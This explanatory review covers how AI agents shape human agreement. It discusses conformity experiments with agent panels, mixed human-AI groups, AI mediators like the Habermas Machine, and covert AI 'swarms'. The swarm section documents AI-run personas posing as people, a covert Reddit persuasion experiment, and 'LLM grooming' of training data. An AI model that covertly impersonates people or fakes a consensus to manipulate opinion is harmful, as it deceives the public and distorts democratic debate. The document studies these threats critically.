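Sasaki and Inaba studied a subtler form of agreement, in which an AI agent joins the person as a fellow listener. They recruited 480 people in Japan for a text chat with an agent that urged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second agent called Yuu also listened. Yuu was sceptical at first, then either began to agree in the third of five exchanges or stayed sceptical to the end. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

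The experiment is better evidence that an unconvinced companion agent weakens persuasion than that a convinced one strengthens it. On a five-point scale, people whose companion, Yuu, stayed unconvinced changed their attitude 0.36 points less than people with no companion. When Yuu was persuaded after a friendly chat, people changed 0.63 points more than those whose Yuu stayed unconvinced. Without the chat, the difference was about 0.2 points and not significant. Having a convinced companion also made no significant difference compared with having none.

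Participants did report a jump in acceptance at the exchange in which Yuu came to agree. But they gave these ratings after the chat ended, and before it began they had practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

### When it is reasonable to give way

A person can change her mind because of what the agents argue or because of how many agree. If an argument persuades her, she doesn't need to assume that the agents reached their views independently. For example, if an agent points out that koalas are marsupials and bears are not, she can look this up, and it doesn't matter whether one agent or five raised the point.

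The number of agents matters only if they could have reached different answers. The odds that five unanimous agents are right may be 69 to 1 or below 3 to 1, depending on how often they copy one another. In the experiments with opposing groups, the agents' agreement was not evidence for their position, because the researchers had arranged it. Lee and Lee's agents opposed whatever the participant had said, so when all of them were opposed, they argued for the truth to people who had started out wrong and for a falsehood to people who had started out right. The main analysis combines these people, so it shows how far they moved but not whether their answers improved.

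Some participants suspected this. One wrote that the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted", but they had no way to check through the interface. The board member can't check from her screen either. Her agents may also have influenced one another. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that language models go along with groups under social pressure.

Wanting to fit in does not justify a belief. Among colleagues it may at least avoid conflict, but the board member has no such relationship with a panel of agents. But resisting the agents is not necessarily more thoughtful. If she holds her view more firmly because five agents pressed her, she is reacting to the pressure rather than their reasons, and they may have been right.

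### How far the findings reach

Each of these experiments took a single sitting, and none of the researchers asked participants for their opinions again days later. Participants reported their views just after the agents had addressed them, so some may have gone along without being convinced. People who said they wanted to eat better also may not have changed what they ate.

Both studies of opposing agents used topics on which few people were likely to hold extreme views. A board member who had campaigned for a phone ban might hardly change their opinion. The experiments also asked everyone to take a position first, so someone with no opinion and no time to form one might be swayed more than the participants were.

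The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and newer models may argue better or sound less repetitive. Neither study of opposing agents had a group of people make the same arguments, so the results do not show whether AI groups exert more or less pressure than human groups.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Asch's finding about allies suggests that including an agent that disagrees with the rest could reduce the group's influence. Sasaki and Inaba's sceptical companion had roughly this effect. In round three of the gradual-switch condition, two agents opposed the participant and one still agreed with her, and opinions on factual claims moved much less than under unanimous opposition. They also moved less in round four, after the last ally had switched. Early support may therefore have a lasting effect, but none of these studies compared a group that stayed split two to one with a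 unanimous group of three.

The quality of the dissent also matters. Lee and Lee's participants wrote that exact dates and definitions made them recheck their facts, while vague or repetitive objections came across as stubborn. A dissenter can also weaken good advice as well as bad, as when Yuu's scepticism made people less willing to eat well. If the board member's three agents are right about phone bans, a fourth told to disagree may talk her out of the correct answer.

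Dissent also takes time to read and answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, added an AI devil's advocate to online discussions in 12 groups of four people. It posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the group's decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. Reported mental workload rose from 3.93 to 4.12, which was not significant, but with only 48 participants the study could easily have missed a modest increase in workload. The researchers did not measure whether the decisions were right.

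Labels could address independence more directly. Lee and Lee propose that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and point out when several agents rely on the same evidence. The board member might then learn that all three reports rest on one review. Lee and Lee did not test such labels, but their participants often resisted when the agents seemed repetitive or scripted, which is indirect evidence that people care whether the agents are independent.

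Labels would probably do less to reduce the wish to fit in, since participants in Song and colleagues' study felt that pressure even though they knew they were talking to machines. A label such as "three different models" could also give false reassurance, because accurate models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. Acting on a label also requires the user to open the sources, which is the work she hoped the agents would save her.

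Researchers could fairly easily test whether labels help. They could show everyone the same messages, tell half the participants that the agents are copies of one model, and tell the other half that they are independent. If both halves changed their opinions equally, labels would be of little use.

Lee and Lee's third proposal is to slow people down when agents converge quickly or confidence rises. The interface could ask for a moment's reflection or a written justification, or it could delay showing that the agents agree. Asking people for their own view at the start is not enough, because participants in both studies of opposing agents gave theirs first and many still shifted their opinions. The board member would have to read each report separately, write down what she now thinks and why, and only then see that all three reached the same conclusion. This would at least spare her the kind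 of remark that made a participant in Song and colleagues' study feel like an outsider.

Nobody has tested the pause in these studies either, and Lee and Lee warn that it adds to people's workload. They suggest reserving the more demanding versions for important decisions. The board member might willingly spend ten extra minutes on a vote that affects every pupil in the district, but she would probably learn to click through the prompt if it appeared whenever she asked her agents anything.

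## How AI members change the agreement a human group reaches

The panel experiments put one person in front of several agents. In a team or a forum, people also influence one another, so an opinion that one member takes from an agent can reach members who never dealt with that agent. If the school board set up a working group on phone bans and let AI agents join, the agents could change what the group agreed on even if no single exchange seemed important.

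### Agreeing on what a shape looks like

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this using a game with no right answer. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds. In each round, the program paired members at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Both partners described it in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more when their sentences were similar, regardless of how good the descriptions were. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not whether their group had any.

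Software turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences have little in common. Consensus strength is the average similarity across all 276 pairs of members in the last round.

| Agents in the group | People in the group | Consensus strength | Difference from the all-human group |
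|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | about 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | about 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | about 4% higher |

Agreement was therefore stronger in groups with a few agents, weaker in groups with a larger minority of agents, and strong again in groups with a large majority of agents. To see who had adapted to whom, Chen and colleagues measured how far each member's last sentence had moved toward the other side's average first sentence. In the group with three agents, the agents seemed to move further than the people, though three agents are too few to be sure. In all groups with eight or more agents, people moved significantly further toward the agents than the agents moved toward them.

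The score of 0.725 covers every pair of members. In a group of 18 agents and six people, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two agents and only 15 consist of two people. The group could therefore score well even if the six people hardly agreed among themselves.

The members' descriptions are better evidence that the people had changed. The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. A language model rated how far each description compared the shape to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.802 in the group with three agents and 0.050 in the group with 18. Part of that drop occurred because agents wrote three-quarters of the descriptions in the second group. But even if all the agents' descriptions scored 0, the six people's descriptions averaged no more than 0.20. Ratings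 for describing the shape as doing something fell from 0.385 to zero, so the people had stopped describing it that way.

This could matter outside the game because a name like "the sitting rabbit" is short and easy to picture. Chen and colleagues cite older research in which such names helped partners understand each other without describing the shape again. They also expect newcomers to find the agents' geometric descriptions harder to learn, but they did not test this.

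Agents also had more influence per member than people did over the group's words. Chen and colleagues took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and counted who had used them in the three rounds after they first came up. They then adjusted the counts for the number of agents and people, so that 50 percent would mean equal influence per member. When agents made up a third of the group, their score was 60.7 percent, which means that an agent used the lasting words about one and a half times as often as a person did in those early rounds. The paper describes the score as the agents' share of the final words, which is a stronger claim than the adjusted counts support.

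### Why the agents had so much influence

The agents' first sentences were similar, as one would expect of copies of one model, while people's varied widely. People adopted their partners' wording more than agents did in the first 20 rounds, and agents changed their own wording less over the game. A person who met several agents would therefore read much the same description each time, while each human partner would offer a different one. Chen and colleagues suggest that agreement broke down in the middle groups because neither side adapted fully to the other.

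They tested this explanation by changing the agents' behaviour in further groups with eight agents. When they told the agents to stick to their wording, consensus fell by another 9.6 percent. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, consensus did not change significantly, but the agents' influence over the ideas in the descriptions fell relative to their influence over the words. With a smaller model that could not keep its descriptions consistent, consensus was 0.725, slightly higher than in the all-human group. Whether a group that is one-third AI agrees less than an all-human group therefore depends on how firmly the agents stick to their wording and which model they run on.

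People's willingness to copy a partner varied with whether they thought the partner was an AI. After the game, they reviewed nine of their own exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In groups where agents were at most half the members, people were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. In the group with 18 agents, they were more willing when they thought the partner was an AI, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. People in that group still agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents.

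Chen and colleagues conclude that people resist AI wording at first and gradually yield to conformity pressure. But their evidence is a difference in willingness between groups, not a change in the same people over time, and it rests on six people's answers. People may also have a simpler reason to copy the agents: in a group with 18 agents, a person's partner is an agent about 78 percent of the time, so writing like an agent is the best way to earn money. Someone might do that without feeling any pressure, and still dislike the result. The working group on phone bans would not pay its members to use the same words, but people who want a meeting to end have a similar incentive.

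### What one group of each kind can show

The number of participants shows that Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each share of agents. Their statistical tests compare members of these groups, whose sentences depended on one another's, so the tests can't show whether a second group with eight agents would also have had trouble agreeing. Some groups find a good description early by luck, and a single group of each kind isn't enough to separate that luck from the effect of the agents.

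Everyone also described the same shape, and all the agents ran on models from the Qwen family. The people were students at Chinese universities who had to write in English. They may have treated the agents' fluent sentences as a model of good English, which native speakers would have less reason to do. Nobody had a stake in how the shape was described. A parent who wants to reach her child by phone in an emergency would probably not give up her position as easily as someone would give up a description of a tangram.

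Chen and colleagues recommend using few agents where people should form their own shared norms, such as in deliberation, and a moderate share in brainstorming, to keep the group from agreeing too soon. Keeping the number low is a sensible precaution, but the experiment is too small to show that one agent in eight is safe and one in three is not. The advice on brainstorming has even weaker support, because the groups with eight and 12 agents failed to match their wording, which does not show that they argued productively.

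### A mixed network that became less polarised

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a question closer to a real dispute, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The experiment started with 25 statements in a five-by-five grid, with yes answers in the upper half and no answers in the lower half. Each participant saw the statement at one position and those next to it, chose the one that "this group would most likely agree with", and rewrote it to reflect the group's likely view. A new participant then took over the position, and the whole grid went through eight rounds.

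One grid had only human participants, and another had equal numbers of people and agents running on Grok-4-Fast. A language model coded each statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 for neutral. Polarisation, measured as the variance of these codes, fell from near 1 to 0.45 in the human grid and to 0.20 in the mixed one. Views at neighbouring positions were also more similar in the mixed grid.

Gaubert and colleagues suggest that the agents may have bridged the two sides by combining their arguments or softening extreme claims. However, they ran the human and mixed networks only once each and describe the results as preliminary. They ran an agents-only network 21 times with the same instructions, and their reported confidence interval implies that final polarisation typically varied by about 0.3 from run to run. The human and mixed networks differed by only 0.25. If human networks vary as much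 as AI networks do, a second pair of runs could easily have shown the opposite result.

The instructions also affected the result. Networks of agents ended at 0.36 on average when the agents looked for the group's view and at 0.57 when they gave their own. The people were also looking for the group's view, so the experiment shows what they thought others would accept, not whether anyone changed their mind about red meat.

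### When people know it is a bot

Chen and colleagues' participants were often reluctant to copy a partner they thought was an AI. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether users of the discussion site Reddit also responded differently to bots than to people. The researchers gave some users a symbolic award from an account that either looked human or was openly a bot. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the user had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including some whose writers got no award.

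Awards did not make people contribute more over the next 12 hours. People who won a bot's lottery contributed less than people who got nothing, but Oda and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so this difference could be due to chance. Users were clearly more likely to send a thank-you message to the account that looked human.

The experiment measured activity, not opinions, and its bot sent one fixed message rather than arguing. Still, it suggests that people outside the laboratory notice when a machine addresses them and react more coolly. Labeling the AI members of a working group would preserve that caution, but it might also lead people to dismiss an agent that is right.

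### AI as mediator

AI has done more to help groups agree when researchers designed it for that purpose. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion.

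Suppose five parents use an AI system to discuss phone bans. Each writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each parent would rank the drafts, based on what that parent wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the parents the winner, or the top few drafts to rank for themselves. The parents write criticisms, the system produces revised drafts in the same way, and the parents vote again.

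The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, since equally good mediators would each be preferred half the time. The machine's greater advantage is speed, as it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). Groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas people in Tessler's 2024 experiments who only read one another's opinions were not.

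If anything, the system seems to favour the minority. Its first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Tessler and colleagues also found no statistical link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs. The results held up in a sample of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, though the original team ran this repeat.

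The participants never spoke to one another, so nobody had to worry about looking foolish in front of the group, and people may have said what they really thought. But they also had no chance to build the trust and empathy that can grow when people argue face to face. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and say it remains unknown whether a policy can last without such trust.

The groups had at most five members, few enough for a human mediator to handle. Given a thousand opinions, a system designed to find the statement with the widest approval might produce a short, bland one, and nobody could easily check whether it had made up some of the views. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further steps. The proposal still needs testing, but it would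 let residents inspect the statement at every stage.

Critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what to optimise and how to combine opinions already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues give this argument some support when they point out that adjusting the voting rule could amplify minority voices, so whoever sets the rule decides how much a minority counts.

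An AI system may also help a group coordinate without writing anything for it. In network experiments, Shirado and Christakis (2017) found that autonomous agents that behaved somewhat randomly improved coordination among people. Gaubert and colleagues mention such noise as another possible reason why their mixed network converged. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, stuck closely to their own descriptions, and the group did better with a less consistent model. However, helping people coordinate on any solution is easier to justify than steering them toward one side of a dispute, and random behaviour that helps people coordinate might only confuse them in a dispute.

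### Participant or tool

Researchers disagree about whether AI should take part in deliberation or only support it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) distinguishes these roles by how people treat the system's output. People treat AI as a tool when they decide what counts as a good reason and use the output in their own thinking. It becomes a participant, which Flechtner calls an epistemic agent, when the group treats its output as reasoning that carries weight of its own. For example, the working group uses AI as a tool when it asks for a list of studies on phone bans, but treats it as a participant when members try to win it over to their side.

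Flechtner argues that current AI systems should not be participants in discussions on questions of value. He bases this on 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, covering 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones for respect and for giving reasons. But before any discussion, the agents' survey answers varied only about a third as much as those of assembly members, so the agents had few different perspectives to bring together.

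Flechtner turned off the random variation in the agents' answers, which makes copies of one model more alike and the comparison somewhat unfair to the agents. But groups that mixed models from different companies had only about half as much variety as the human groups. Giving agents personas drawn from real participants' survey answers raised the variety above the human level, but the agents' discussions still did not make their reasoning more consistent. These groups consisted entirely of AI, whereas in a group of two dozen people and one agent, the people supply the variety.

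Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, also want AI to support deliberation without replacing it. They distinguish between finding agreement among statements that people have written and generating a new statement for people to accept. They think generating a new statement risks replacing the group's work with the machine's. *Toward building deliberative digital media* similarly warns that showing people an AI-written consensus statement might be "leading the witness", but adds that a well-designed interface could make such a system very effective.

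By this distinction, the Habermas Machine is more than a tool because it writes every sentence the group votes on, even though people supply the opinions and criticisms. A single AI member of a working group writes far less of the final text, so a mediator does not necessarily have less influence than a member.

Some evidence suggests that AI can improve a conversation without determining its outcome. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a heated political chat an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither person's policy positions changed.

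The argument for giving AI a larger role is that deliberation takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a very fast mediator, participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would bring many more views into a discussion, including those of parents who work evenings and never attend a board meeting. Enríquez and colleagues would reply that people gain from deliberation by doing it themselves, and that agreement is worth less if they have learned nothing from one another.

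Which side is right depends largely on what the group needs. If the working group only wants wording for a notice that everyone can accept, it loses little by letting an AI system draft it. But if the group is recommending a ban and an AI agent does the arguing, the members would be no better able to explain the decision than a board that simply votes as its advisers recommend.

### Less disagreement or better reasoning

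Polarisation can fall without anyone reasoning better. In Gaubert and colleagues' mixed network, the statements denying that red meat causes disease disappeared, leaving mostly "yes" and neutral ones. A network with only those two kinds of statement can't have a polarisation score above 0.25, whatever the quality of its arguments. The score would have been just as low if the "yes" statements had disappeared instead. The researchers recorded which side each statement took, but not whether it matched the medical evidence.

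People may have agreed with the Habermas Machine's statements because they took in one another's reasons, or because the system produced wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Flechtner argues that the 2024 results fit both explanations, because the researchers measured how much people liked the statements and how far their views converged. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design did not account for the quality of the information behind people's opinions.

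Flechtner favours a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "pupils need to be reachable in an emergency", and rank a list of policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are (ρ<sub>C</sub>) and how similar their policy rankings are (ρ<sub>P</sub>), both as correlations. Then:

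DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ<sub>C</sub> − ρ<sub>P</sub>| over all pairs

Suppose two members of the working group weigh the considerations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.8, but rank the policies quite differently, with a correlation of 0.1. The gap of 0.7 lowers the group's score, because people who care about the same things would be expected to want similar policies. If two other members disagree about both, with a correlation of −0.5 on each, the gap is zero. Their disagreement about policies makes sense given what each of them cares about.

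In the 12 human assemblies, people's preferences came to fit their reasons better during deliberation, raising the index by about 0.10, while the spread of their answers fell by only about 6 percent. Groups of AI agents gained only about 0.03, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and their scores fell on some ethically contested topics.

The index measures whether a group's views are consistent, not whether they are true, so a group whose members share a mistake can still score very well. For a question that depends partly on facts, researchers would also have to test what people know.

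None of the experiments with mixed groups used the index or a test of knowledge. A researcher could set up several working groups on phone bans, let AI agents join half of them, and have each person rate the considerations, rank the policies and answer factual questions before and after the discussion. A few weeks later, each person would explain their group's recommendation without help. If the groups with agents agreed more but their human members could explain less, the agents would have reduced disagreement without improving their reasoning.

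## How covert AI accounts can fake public agreement

People still feel pressure to agree with an adviser or teammate they know is a machine, but knowing can make them warier, as Chen and colleagues found in groups where agents were not the majority. Covert accounts remove this protection by posing as people. If the vote on phone bans sets off a discussion in an online parents' group, the board member may count the commenters on each side without suspecting that one operator controls forty of them. This false appearance that many independent people agree is called synthetic consensus.

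### What makes a swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- They keep lasting identities and remember earlier exchanges.
- They pursue shared goals but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to people's responses and to signals from the platform.
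- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts, or botnets, mostly repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule, which made them fairly easy to spot. Many current operations fall between a botnet and a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information ecosystems, does not count an operation as a swarm if people direct the accounts and use AI only to write the messages. It concludes that the components of swarms already exist, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

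### Why one operator can pass for a crowd

Faking a crowd used to require either a large staff or a lot of repetition. Saman Nazari, a researcher at the pro-democracy group Alliance4Europe, explains in Modern Ghana's *How deepfakes and cloned voices are distorting Europe's elections* that operators once pasted the same text everywhere but now have AI reword it for different accounts and audiences. In a parents' group, for example, one account might pose as a nurse who worries about sleep and another as a grandfather who misses conversation at dinner. The accounts could even disagree about details, which would make them look more independent.

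Few parents have time to read the research on school phone bans, so it is sensible to consider how many people support a ban, as long as they formed their opinions independently. Forty accounts run by one operator provide at most one person's evidence, and none if the operator would have argued for the ban whatever the research showed. An elected school board member has a second reason to count supporters, because what parents want matters to her decision even when they are wrong about the facts. A fake majority misleads her about both the evidence for the ban and what parents want.

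Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to plant the same story in communities that rarely agree with one another. Support for a claim looks more independent when it seems to come from both left and right than when it comes from only one side.

### Silencing the other side

People who think they are alone in their view may keep it to themselves, so a fake majority can keep a real majority quiet without threatening anyone. Operators can also attack dissenters directly. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician in what looks like spontaneous public anger, and that the target might withdraw from public life before anyone found out the anger was faked.

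People already do this without swarms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. In one campaign, operators spread a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian. In another, they claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo to get X to restrict his account. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account but could not confirm why. The effort evidently took a lot of labour, and a swarm would need less.

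### Text written for AI systems to absorb

An operator can also use fake accounts to influence AI systems. These systems learn from text on the web and search it for answers, so a claim that appears on hundreds of sites may reach people who never visit any of them. Schroeder and colleagues call the long-term version of this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models it targets.

Their example is Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of domains. Its sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that they are mainly meant for the software that collects text for AI companies. The EU's diplomatic service makes a similar accusation, according to iefimerida's *Οι ελληνικές εκλογές και η νέα κλίμακα της παραπληροφόρησης στην Ε.Ε*, a Greek news report. This is evidence about the operators' purpose, but it does not show how much of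 the material remains after AI companies filter their training data, or how often chatbots repeat it.

Copying a claim across many sites may do little to make it more convincing. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had agents prepare briefings from reports that rested on one unsupported assertion. The agents wrongly treated the claim as verified in 78.3 percent of cases when several publishers carried the reports and 75.0 percent when only one did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the agents already accepted the claim so often from one publisher, adding more had little room to raise the rate. The agents ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and stronger models may check claims more carefully.

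Boots also tested corrections. Agents repaired 36 of 63 reports when the correction identified the later reports that depended on the false claim, and 16 of 63 when it did not. Taking down the original article may therefore achieve little if its copies and summaries stay online.

### What investigators have documented

Much of the detailed evidence comes from AI companies' own investigations. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign of wider spread, and Category 4 means the material reached mainstream media.

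Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the operation closest to a swarm. A commercial service ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. A person still built the system and set its aims. The campaigns that The Indian Express attributed to groups in Iran, China and Israel might fit the definition of a swarm better, but that account relies largely on unnamed sources.

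OpenAI described two more cases in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) covers Storm-1516, a Russian operation that stages fake videos.

| Operation | What the accounts did | Measured reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
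| Influence service for hire | Over 100 personas promoted clients' politics | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral | Anthropic, 2025 |
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Fake readers defended an alleged cult leader | Usually under ten reactions per Facebook post; some articles reached news sites; low Category 4 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", United States | Invented Americans blamed data centres for electricity prices | Little or no engagement; Category 1 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
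| International Burke Institute | Apparently ordinary users promoted a supposed think tank | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels; low Category 3 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Storm-1516, United States | Bots and influencers spread a fake video about a Senate candidate | About 857,000 views in 24 hours | KPBS, October 2026 |

Fake accounts probably contributed little to the largest audience in the table. Fifteen suspected bots shared the Storm-1516 videos at once, but three accounts with large followings then posted one of them. "Trolling Stone" likewise reached Category 4 by getting articles onto news sites rather than through its comments. Anthropic's figure may overstate the personas' reach, because it counts the real accounts they engaged with, whose owners may have paid no attention.

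Fake accounts can be numerous and still have a small audience. The monitoring company Cyabra studied about 274,000 posts on six races in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. It judged roughly one post in nine to be inauthentic, yet real users accounted for 99.8 percent of views on X. Fake accounts were more prominent in replies to the candidates' own posts, and they wrote a quarter of those replies in the race for governor of Georgia. Cyabra sells this kind of monitoring, and its estimates depend on its own classification of accounts.

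It is often unclear who runs an account and why. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated pro-Trump influencers. Some posts had more than half a million views. TikTok called the accounts spam from people seeking engagement and said it saw no covert influence operation, while the newspaper pointed to clusters of accounts that shared wording, pictures and sound effects.

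These cases are also a skewed sample. Investigators find the operations that make mistakes, so a more skilful one could be missing from the record. An AI company also sees only what passes through its own models. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who later became prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

### What experiments have tested

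In the best-known and most disputed field experiment on covert AI persuasion, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers four months from November 2024.

The team assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments earned a delta 17 percent of the time, and comments that drew on a guess at the post author's age, politics and other traits earned one 18 percent of the time. Comments from a model trained on the forum's successful comments earned one 9 percent of the time. Human comments earned one 3 percent of the time.

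That comparison favors the AI because the human comments were not part of the random assignment and included anything people chose to write, while the software wrote 16 drafts for each post and picked the best. The team also excluded more than half of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, which could bias the rates if people who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts. A delta comes from someone who has asked to hear objections, and it doesn't show that the new view lasted.

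The ethical objections were more serious. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that nobody on the forum had consented and that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes, but they were not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish after Reddit threatened legal action. Other scientists can therefore examine only a short summary.

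According to the summary, forum users never raised the concern that the comments might come from AI. But Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts.

The study's main limitation here is that it tested single arguments rather than fake majorities. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites more relevant work on how forged comments bias people's perception of public opinion. In the experiments with panels of agents, people did shift their views when all the agents disagreed with them, but they knew they were talking to machines.

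### Whether any of this changes public opinion

No one has shown that a swarm caused a large shift of opinion outside the lab. The strongest claims about swarms are forecasts, and Schroeder and colleagues say their proposed pathways to harm depend on how platforms, media and politicians behave. Simulations can't yet provide the missing evidence. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) models how opinions spread among AI agents and cautions against treating such agents as substitutes for people without independent validation.

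Sceptics can point to the large covert operation that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material. AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to read them. One of the operators in OpenAI's February report produced a batch of tweets from a single prompt, and six appeared on different accounts. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

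Political views are also hard to change, especially when a stranger's post competes with family, party and experience. Schroeder and colleagues note that conversations with AI have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratories. The participants, however, had agreed to pay attention. Schroeder and colleagues also argue that the cost and slowness of human labour hampered the 2016 operation, and that AI would reduce both. That is a fair reason not to treat the 2016 evidence as conclusive, but it doesn't show that people outside a laboratory would pay the same attention.

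A swarm of covert AI accounts can affect public debate without changing what people privately think. A father who opposes a school phone ban might read the parents' group, conclude that nearly everyone else wants the ban, and stay home from the board meeting. A survey would show no change in his opinion, but the board would hear one fewer objection. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the central risk as the illusion that "everyone is saying this", not only false content.

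This reply is plausible, but it also hasn't been tested in the field, and the father still has to see the fake majority before it can discourage him. Forty accounts would go unnoticed in a national election, but they could dominate a parents' group with two hundred members. Most of the documented operations aimed at national or international audiences, where fake accounts face the most competition for attention.

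### When people stop believing real crowds

Knowing that swarms exist also does harm. Suppose five neighbours all tell the board member that phone bans help, and they are as reliable and independent as the five independent agents in the earlier calculation. If she had no view beforehand, the odds that they are right are again 69 to 1.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one operator runs all five accounts and would have pushed for bans whether or not they help. If bans do help, the chance of five yeses is 0.9 × 0.168 + 0.1, or 0.251. If they don't, it is 0.9 × 0.0024 + 0.1, or 0.102. The odds fall to about 2.5 to 1. If she thinks the chance of a single operator is only 1 percent, the odds are still just 14 to 1. A careful reader with this suspicion has good reason to give the neighbours' agreement little weight, even though the neighbours are real.

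Less careful readers may use suspicion of fake accounts as an excuse to dismiss real people. A board member who dislikes a parents' campaign can call it a bot attack, and the parents will struggle to prove otherwise. Schroeder and colleagues warn of such false accusations, and add that some operators of fake accounts may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust.

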